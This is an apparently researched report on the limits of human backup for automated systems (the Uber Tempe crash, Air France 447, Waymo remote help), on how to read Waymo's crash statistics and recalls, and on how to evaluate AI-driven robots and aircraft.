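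Drivers who keep their eyes on the road can still fail to take over. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. These drivers had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it.

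In other experiments, researchers sound an alert and measure how long drivers take to steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a phone. Some takeovers are much slower. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over without urgency, and the drivers' times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

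Drivers also adapt to the systems that monitor them. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they set off nearly 3,900 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They learned how quickly they had to respond to stop a warning from escalating, and did other things between warnings.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

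On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, relied heavily on its operator, the one Uber employee assigned to catch its mistakes. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so if avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it rechecked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert her during that second. If the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit after that, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other.

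Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
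| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", soon expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the one-second wait begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The wait ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
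| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from her. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done little to prevent it. Five months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000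 times, so operators had good reason to expect an uneventful trip.

Uber later put a second operator back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software to brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Planning for inattention in this way is more realistic than relying on a rule against phones to prevent it.

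### Air France 447

Airline crews have more training, more time and a second pilot, yet they can still misunderstand the situation they take over from the automation. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left to rest, and the less experienced of two copilots was flying. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs what followed.

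At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The copilot said "I have the controls" almost at once, which is an excellent takeover time by the usual measure.

The procedure for unreliable airspeed is mainly to hold a suitable pitch and thrust. Instead, the copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat. At 2:10:51 a continuous stall warning began, meaning that the wings were about to lose much of their lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell.

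By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board. The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but the aircraft left its safe flying range in the first minute. After that, the BEA thought, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

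Much of the confusion was about modes. The flight controls had switched from "normal law", which keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft, to a version of "alternate law", which does not. The second copilot announced the change, but the BEA suspects that the copilot who was flying didn't understand what it meant and still believed the aircraft could not stall. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but displayed no message about it to the crew. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and returned in different modes, which may have prompted the copilot who was flying to raise the nose.

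The stall warning then became misleading. The computers reject readings of the airflow angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The copilot reacted at least twice by pulling the nose up, which silenced the warning.

Loss of skill is harder to measure, but autopilots do nearly all the flying at cruising height. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

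Other crews who lost their airspeed readings had also often skipped the procedure and doubted the stall warning, so the accident is hard to blame on an unusually bad crew. Those other crews kept their aircraft under control, so the manufacturer, the airline and regulators believed that the procedure was an adequate defence. The failure was officially classified as "major" on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft and quickly diagnose the problem. Boeing made a similar assumption about the 737 MAX. The BEA pointed out that a crew who lose control at the start may also be unable to make the diagnosis, so both defences can fail together.

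On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and held them solely culpable. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), a lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found carelessness but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the legal battle is set to continue.

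### Remote help for robotaxis

A driverless taxi can contact staff elsewhere. Companies differ in how much those staff monitor or control the cars, according to LexisNexis. InsideEVs reports that Waymo's cars contact "fleet response" agents in unusual situations. An agent sees the car's camera images and can answer a question or suggest a route, while the onboard software keeps driving.

Asking a remote agent for help works for problems that can wait, such as how to get around a badly parked van, but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the agent needs three seconds to understand the images and reply, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in that time. The car must therefore be able to keep itself safe without help, usually by stopping.

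On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS points out that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

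Staffing for an average day is inadequate when one event affects the whole fleet. If 500 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, ten agents can handle 1,200 requests an hour, more than twice as many as they receive. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, 6,000 requests arrive in an hour and four out of five have to wait.

The same event may also cut the connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage disrupted cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars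 can cope with an earthquake.

Waymo responded with a software update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reports. That should shorten the queue, but it also requires more trust in the software. If none of the 7,000 crossings led to a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one collision per 2,300 crossings. That isn't very reassuring, especially since agents had approved some of those crossings.

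### Accidents that people prevented

Human backups can still be useful. Pilots landed Qantas flight 72 after its computers twice pushed the nose down, and other crews safely handled the same loss of airspeed readings that began the Air France accident.

Trained supervisors have prevented collisions on the road too. In 2020 Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all of it with an operator at the wheel. The cars were in 18 collisions, many of them minor, and simulations indicated that another 29 would have happened if operators had not taken over. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented about six in ten collisions. But they were professionals, and the result may not carry over to a commuter in a private car.

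People are most useful in situations that developers didn't foresee. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a truck driver who backed up slowly in front of a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up too. A human driver would probably have understood, but the shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't reverse, so they collided. Driverless cars have become far more capable since then, but a person with time to think can still help with a problem nobody anticipated.

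Software can also be the backup, which keeps the person busy driving. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo with its emergency braking switched on either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In September 2026 EASA warned Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person also needs training, suitable alerts, and a workable way to override the machine and recover.

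### Questions to ask about a human backup

- How much time is there between the first sign a person could notice and the last moment when acting would help? The answer should allow for slow people as well as average ones.
- What will the person be doing after months without a failure? Volunteers who know that a test is coming are poor evidence.
- Will the machine tell them what has failed and which protections have gone?
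- When did they last practise the task by hand, in realistic conditions and without knowing what would go wrong?
- How many machines could need the same person at once, and what will each do if nobody answers?
- What protects everyone else if the person misses the problem?
- How safe is the machine with the person left out of the calculation? If it meets its target only because someone is supposed to catch nine mistakes out of ten, the maker needs evidence for that nine.

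## Reading the safety record of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same places.

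| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 182 | About 1,023 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Pedestrian hurt | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist hurt | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and mileage. Every crash is counted, whoever caused it. The pedestrian figures show no sign that Waymo's cars have shifted risk onto people on foot.

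### How Waymo works out the human rate

Waymo has to report its crashes, including very minor ones, to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. People rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing Waymo's raw total with that for human drivers would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

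Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.8.

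Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or the drivers involved. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A Waymo car usually collides with somebody else's car, so the fair comparison is with the human rate per driver. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the rate per crash would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

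An injury crash is one in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo. Waymo counts any alleged injury, however slight, while the human figure depends on what the police recorded. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upward to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. This adjustment is the easiest step to challenge because the estimate is national and reporting habits differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

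The airbag figures are a useful check because they include no such correction. Waymo's injury figures could also be lower partly because its cars sometimes travel empty, but an empty car's airbags still open in a crash. The reduction in crashes that open an airbag is the same 82 per cent.

The benchmark has other limits. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The record therefore does not directly show whether Waymo meets Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver. To match Waymo, such a driver would need an injury crash rate 5.6 times lower than the average. Some people probably drive that safely, but nobody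 has measured how many.

### What outside researchers found

Waymo's researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. An earlier Waymo paper found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The distance has since grown nearly fortyfold, and the result has hardly changed.

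The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, measured safety by insurance claims instead of police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than cars driven by people. Waymo's cars are new and well equipped, which might explain part of the difference, so the researchers also compared them with recent models driven by people. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

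The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

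Judging crashes by hand is subjective, but even if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had belonged in the count, its rate would still have been 36 per cent lower than the human rate. People also often fail to report crashes that they should, which makes the human rate in the study too low. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. If those were wrong, the IIHS study and Waymo's would both be wrong.

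The two analyses differ most on Austin, followed by San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. In San Francisco the rate was only 35 per cent lower, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo's analysis, which counts injury crashes, shows reductions of 84 per cent in Austin and 90 per cent in San Francisco, the largest of any area. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small reduction IIHS found in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If the city's police seldom record minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are.

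The San Francisco area has a large effect on the headline figure because Waymo puts the human injury rate there at 6.71 crashes per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. The area accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 54 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In the other four areas together, the reduction is still 73 per cent.

Waymo does best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Its advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, which suggests that Waymo's cars don't invite such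 crashes by braking needlessly.

### Three or four expected deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate since 2014 as about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that would mean three or four deaths:

2.713 × 1.1 ≈ 3.0 and 2.713 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. At least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most about three crashes in its comparison were fatal. The category excludes crashes for which Waymo hasn't obtained the police report. The table covers each possible number of fatal crashes, counting one death per crash.

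| Fatal crashes | Chance that average human drivers would have had so few | 95% upper limit on the true rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2–5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 11–20% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 27–43% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 47–65% | 2.9 |

Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles implies that even a record with no fatal crashes would only just rule out the human rate. With one or more fatal crashes, the result could easily be luck. The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes fast rural roads, where Waymo doesn't drive, so the right figure for city streets may be lower. But it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while a Waymo's record includes every death in its crashes, which makes the fair figure higher.

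Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Its figures for serious injuries are much stronger evidence. Its cars were in three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers. Even the top of the 95 per cent range for its long-run average, about nine crashes, is 85 per cent below the human figure. Serious-injury crashes resemble fatal ones more than minor bumps do, so it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, though the data on deaths do not yet prove it.

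A billion miles would probably settle the question. Average drivers would be expected to cause at least 11 deaths over that distance, with about a one in 800 chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in its four older areas in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would reach a billion miles in about four years, or sooner if it keeps growing.

### What Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies disclose

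IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and IIHS reports that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. The researchers counted ten police-reportable crashes for Amazon's Zoox. That would be a quarter of the human rate in the study if Zoox had driven ten million miles, but two and a half times that rate if it had driven one million. IIHS has urged NHTSA to require standard mileage reports from every company.

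Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Tesla's driverless taxis because of the same gap. Tesla does publish the distance between crashes for cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, but a driver watches that system and can step in. The figures therefore measure the car and driver together and are of little use for judging how the car would do alone.

The American reporting order does not cover the taxis that companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in China. If one of them announced 100 million kilometres (62 million miles) without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 4.8 deaths per 100 million miles by the 3/n rule, more than three times the rate for human drivers in America. To judge such a claim, an outsider would also need to know what the company counts as an accident, whether anyone was supervising the cars, and how often human drivers crash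 on the same roads.

Researchers can still learn something without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all the companies that report to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. If a company has a smaller share of its crashes at intersections than human drivers do, its cars may be especially good at intersections or especially bad at everything else. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot measure crash rates.

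### One mistake in every car

A software update can spread a fault to thousands of cars overnight, unlike a human driver's bad habit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one such update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus.

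Each of the two parts made sense on its own, but their interaction was dangerous, as has happened in several aircraft incidents. Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation happened on 22 September. Installing updates in stages is a good precaution, but it can miss a fault that appears only in an uncommon situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus.

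Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo owns all the cars, so nobody had to bring one to a workshop. Airlines needed mechanics to load the older software onto their A320s, and many pacemaker patients have to visit a clinic for an update. Updating is easier for Waymo, which makes it easier both to correct a mistake throughout the fleet and to spread one.

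A long safety record can hide a bad update. Waymo's cars were covering about 3.5 million miles a week in early 2026. Suppose an update made injury crashes ten times as frequent and ran for two weeks before anyone noticed. The fleet would have about 47 injury crashes in that time instead of five, almost twice the rate of human drivers. Yet its overall record would slip only from 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 78 per cent fewer.

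Waymo pools the data from all its software versions because splitting it makes each result less certain. This reason was stronger when the fleet was small. At the 2026 pace, a version that runs for six weeks covers about 21 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 79 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 14. A difference that large would be easy to detect, so Waymo could now publish injury rates for each major release.

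The usual margins of error assume that crashes happen independently, but cars that share a fault can crash for the same reason. If seven cars make the same mistake at the same place on one night, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

### Into the work zones

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six earlier cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The software had either failed to recognise the work zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

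After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a better way of tracking planned closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area cases, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The recall's software update was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

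It wasn't enough to keep Waymos out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to both its taxi service and its driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. They had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo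 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which brings its total to at least eight. These are the most recent five:

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones |
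| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had been obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. On 30 November it still had no fix for the closed-lane problem, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

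Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its 11 latest entries into closed lanes. But by the 3/n rule, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about one in four per entry. The people at risk include road workers on foot, whom drivers expect to be safe behind the cones.

The school-bus fix may not have worked fully either. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

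### The critics and the crash rate

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon specialist who criticised Waymo after the San Francisco blackout, wrote *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* after the June recall. He argued that Waymo had now made the same mistake with floods, school buses and work zones. Each time, it kept operating after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and it issued a recall only after prominent news coverage. He asked why anyone should believe the next fix would work, and whether greater reliance on machine learning had made the software harder to correct. The 11 new entries into closed lanes support his doubts about the fixes. Waymo hasn't published enough about the cause to show whether machine learning is the reason.

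Cummings argued more broadly in 2021 that systems based on machine learning were not mature enough for safety-critical work because they cope badly with uncertainty. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence against that conclusion as a general claim about driverless cars in the cities Waymo serves. But a work zone, where cones and temporary signs override the usual lanes, is the sort of situation that worried her.

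Waymo responded to criticism of the June recall by saying that it had restricted freeway driving and told regulators before anyone required it to, according to Quartz (2026). It can also point out that people drive past stopped school buses and into closed lanes, and that nobody can recall human drivers. The list of recalls is long partly because one company is responsible for every car and has good records of what each car did.

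But the low crash rate doesn't address Koopman's main point. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash statistics, so the 82 per cent figure would be the same whether there were no such violations or hundreds. That figure also covers only surface streets, while the work-zone failures happened on freeways. Waymo plans to publish separate freeway results once its cars have driven enough miles on them, but the cars can't add to that mileage while they stay off freeways.

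## Judging robots and aircraft that must handle open-ended tasks

A Waymo car does one task, in cities and on roads that Waymo chooses. A household robot has neither limit. Its owner might ask it to fetch a glass or carry a pan of hot oil, in a home that nobody at the company has seen. CLM, an American association of insurance claims professionals, lists several that are already on sale or in homes: Unitree's R1 at $4,900, 1X's NEO at $20,000, and Figure AI's Figure 03, which entered home trials in late 2025.

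### From an instruction to a movement

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Developers train it on sequences of language, images and robot actions, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put an apple on a plate. Speech recognition turns the words into text. The model receives the text, an image of the scene and the robot's state, such as its joint positions. According to *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the model converts these into lists of numbers that a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can process together. The model then outputs speeds for the robot's hand or turning forces for its joints, which ordinary control software passes to the motors.

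The model usually produces actions in batches. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports batches of up to 50 actions for one model, π0. If a robot performed 50 actions a second and finished each batch before using a new image, its last action would rely on an image about a second old. A child could put a hand in the way during that second, and the image would not show it.

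Nobody can record demonstrations of every household task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes how RT-2, a Google model from 2023, eased this problem by starting from a network that had already learned from the web. A robot built this way may recognise a banana even if none of its demonstrations included one. Homes are full of complicated combinations of the scenes, objects and actions in the training data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that handling such combinations is the hardest task for these models.

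### Nothing definite to check against

Judging a machine usually starts with describing where it will work. For the network that reads runway signs, engineers could list airports, lighting and taxiing speeds. For a home robot, 200 objects, 20 actions and 50 places make 200,000 combinations, not counting conditions such as a wet floor or a dog in the room. Many of those combinations are safe for the same reasons, so engineers wouldn't have to test each one, but they would need to know which ones are alike.

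Hazard analysis is also harder because the danger depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. A robot can hand someone a spoon or a knife with almost the same arm movement. A company could forbid the robot from handling knives, but it would also have to recognise anything else as dangerous, probably using the same network whose mistakes the ban is meant to guard against.

There is no written requirement to verify the robot against, because the requirement changes with every instruction. For example, "tidy the kitchen" could mean putting a bottle of pills in a cupboard, which might be right in a home with toddlers but wrong for someone who needs to see the bottle to remember a dose.

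Engineers can still make the problem manageable by restricting something else, such as the task, the surroundings or the robot's strength. Three machines that use AI show how much this helps: SRT-H, a surgical robot; the X-62A, a fighter aircraft that AI has flown; and Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot. Garmin Autoland, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, is a useful contrast because its task is narrow.

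The table shows that their records alone prove little. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The 3/n rule approximates this limit but is less accurate when n is small.

| Machine | Record | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H | 8 pig gallbladders, no failures | 31% of operations |
| X-62A | 21 test flights, no reported breach of safe-flight norms | 13% of flights |
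| Digit | 65,000 hours, supposing nobody was hurt | 1 injury per 22,000 hours |
| Autoland | 1 emergency landing in service, successful | 95% of emergencies |

Anyone who trusts one of these machines must therefore be relying mostly on how its makers have limited the task and guarded against mistakes.

### A robot that corrects its own surgery

SRT-H performs the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that had been removed from the animals and that it had not trained on. They report that it succeeded on all eight.

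The system has two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first, a planner, examines recent camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it instead issues a correction, such as to move the right arm to the right. The team trained the networks on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some of these, people deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover, according to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025).

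Recovering from mistakes matters because the procedure has 17 steps. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could not correct a mistake, it would complete all 17 only 84 per cent of the time. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports that the planner chose the right correction 70 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent and every right correction worked, two attempts would fix 91 per cent of mistakes and three would fix 97 per cent. Repeated attempts can fix a missed grasp, but not a cut through the wrong tube.

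People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon. A removed organ doesn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye as a substitute for blood, but dye doesn't reproduce the urgency of a cut artery. In July 2026 the American College of Surgeons reported that humanoid robots had performed gallbladder surgery on live pigs, but surgeons controlled the robots remotely (ACS's *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026)).

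Results like these are also hard to compare across systems. *SutureBot* (2025) introduced a benchmark for stitching wounds because surgical robotics had no established one. It sensibly measures precision as well as completion, since a robot can finish a row of stitches but put them in the wrong place.

Even so, SRT-H is much easier to judge than a household robot. The organs it operates on vary, but surgeons know what each step should achieve and can list many of the ways it could go wrong. The plain-language instructions also let a surgeon see what the robot is about to do and correct it by speaking.

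### AI in a fighter aircraft

DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reports that AI programs from four developers flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. Within a year of the first flights, the AI was flying mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting.

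The X-62A is easier to guard with a runtime monitor than a kitchen robot is, even though it looks far more dangerous. The aircraft flew in test airspace with no bystanders close by. The main dangers were hitting the other aircraft, hitting the ground and overstressing the airframe, and conventional instruments can measure how near each of these is. In a dogfight, an AI program can choose manoeuvres that no engineer anticipated, but a safety limit such as a minimum distance applies to all of them.

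Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video as evidence that the aircraft never broke human pilots' norms for safe flight. That is encouraging, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The 13 per cent limit in the table is therefore too favourable, because it would hold only if the software had stayed the same.

The US Air Force has since extended its tests beyond this one aircraft. In July 2026 it announced that an AI program was flying an F-16 from a group it had converted for autonomous tests (DARPA (2026)). More aircraft will produce evidence faster, but only about the kind of flying they do. A good record in dogfights is weak evidence of how the same program would handle airliners around a busy airport.

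### Landing a plane when the pilot can't

Garmin Autoland has a much narrower task. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if it detects that the pilot is no longer responding. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the system contacts air traffic control, lands the aircraft, stops on the runway and shuts down the engines.

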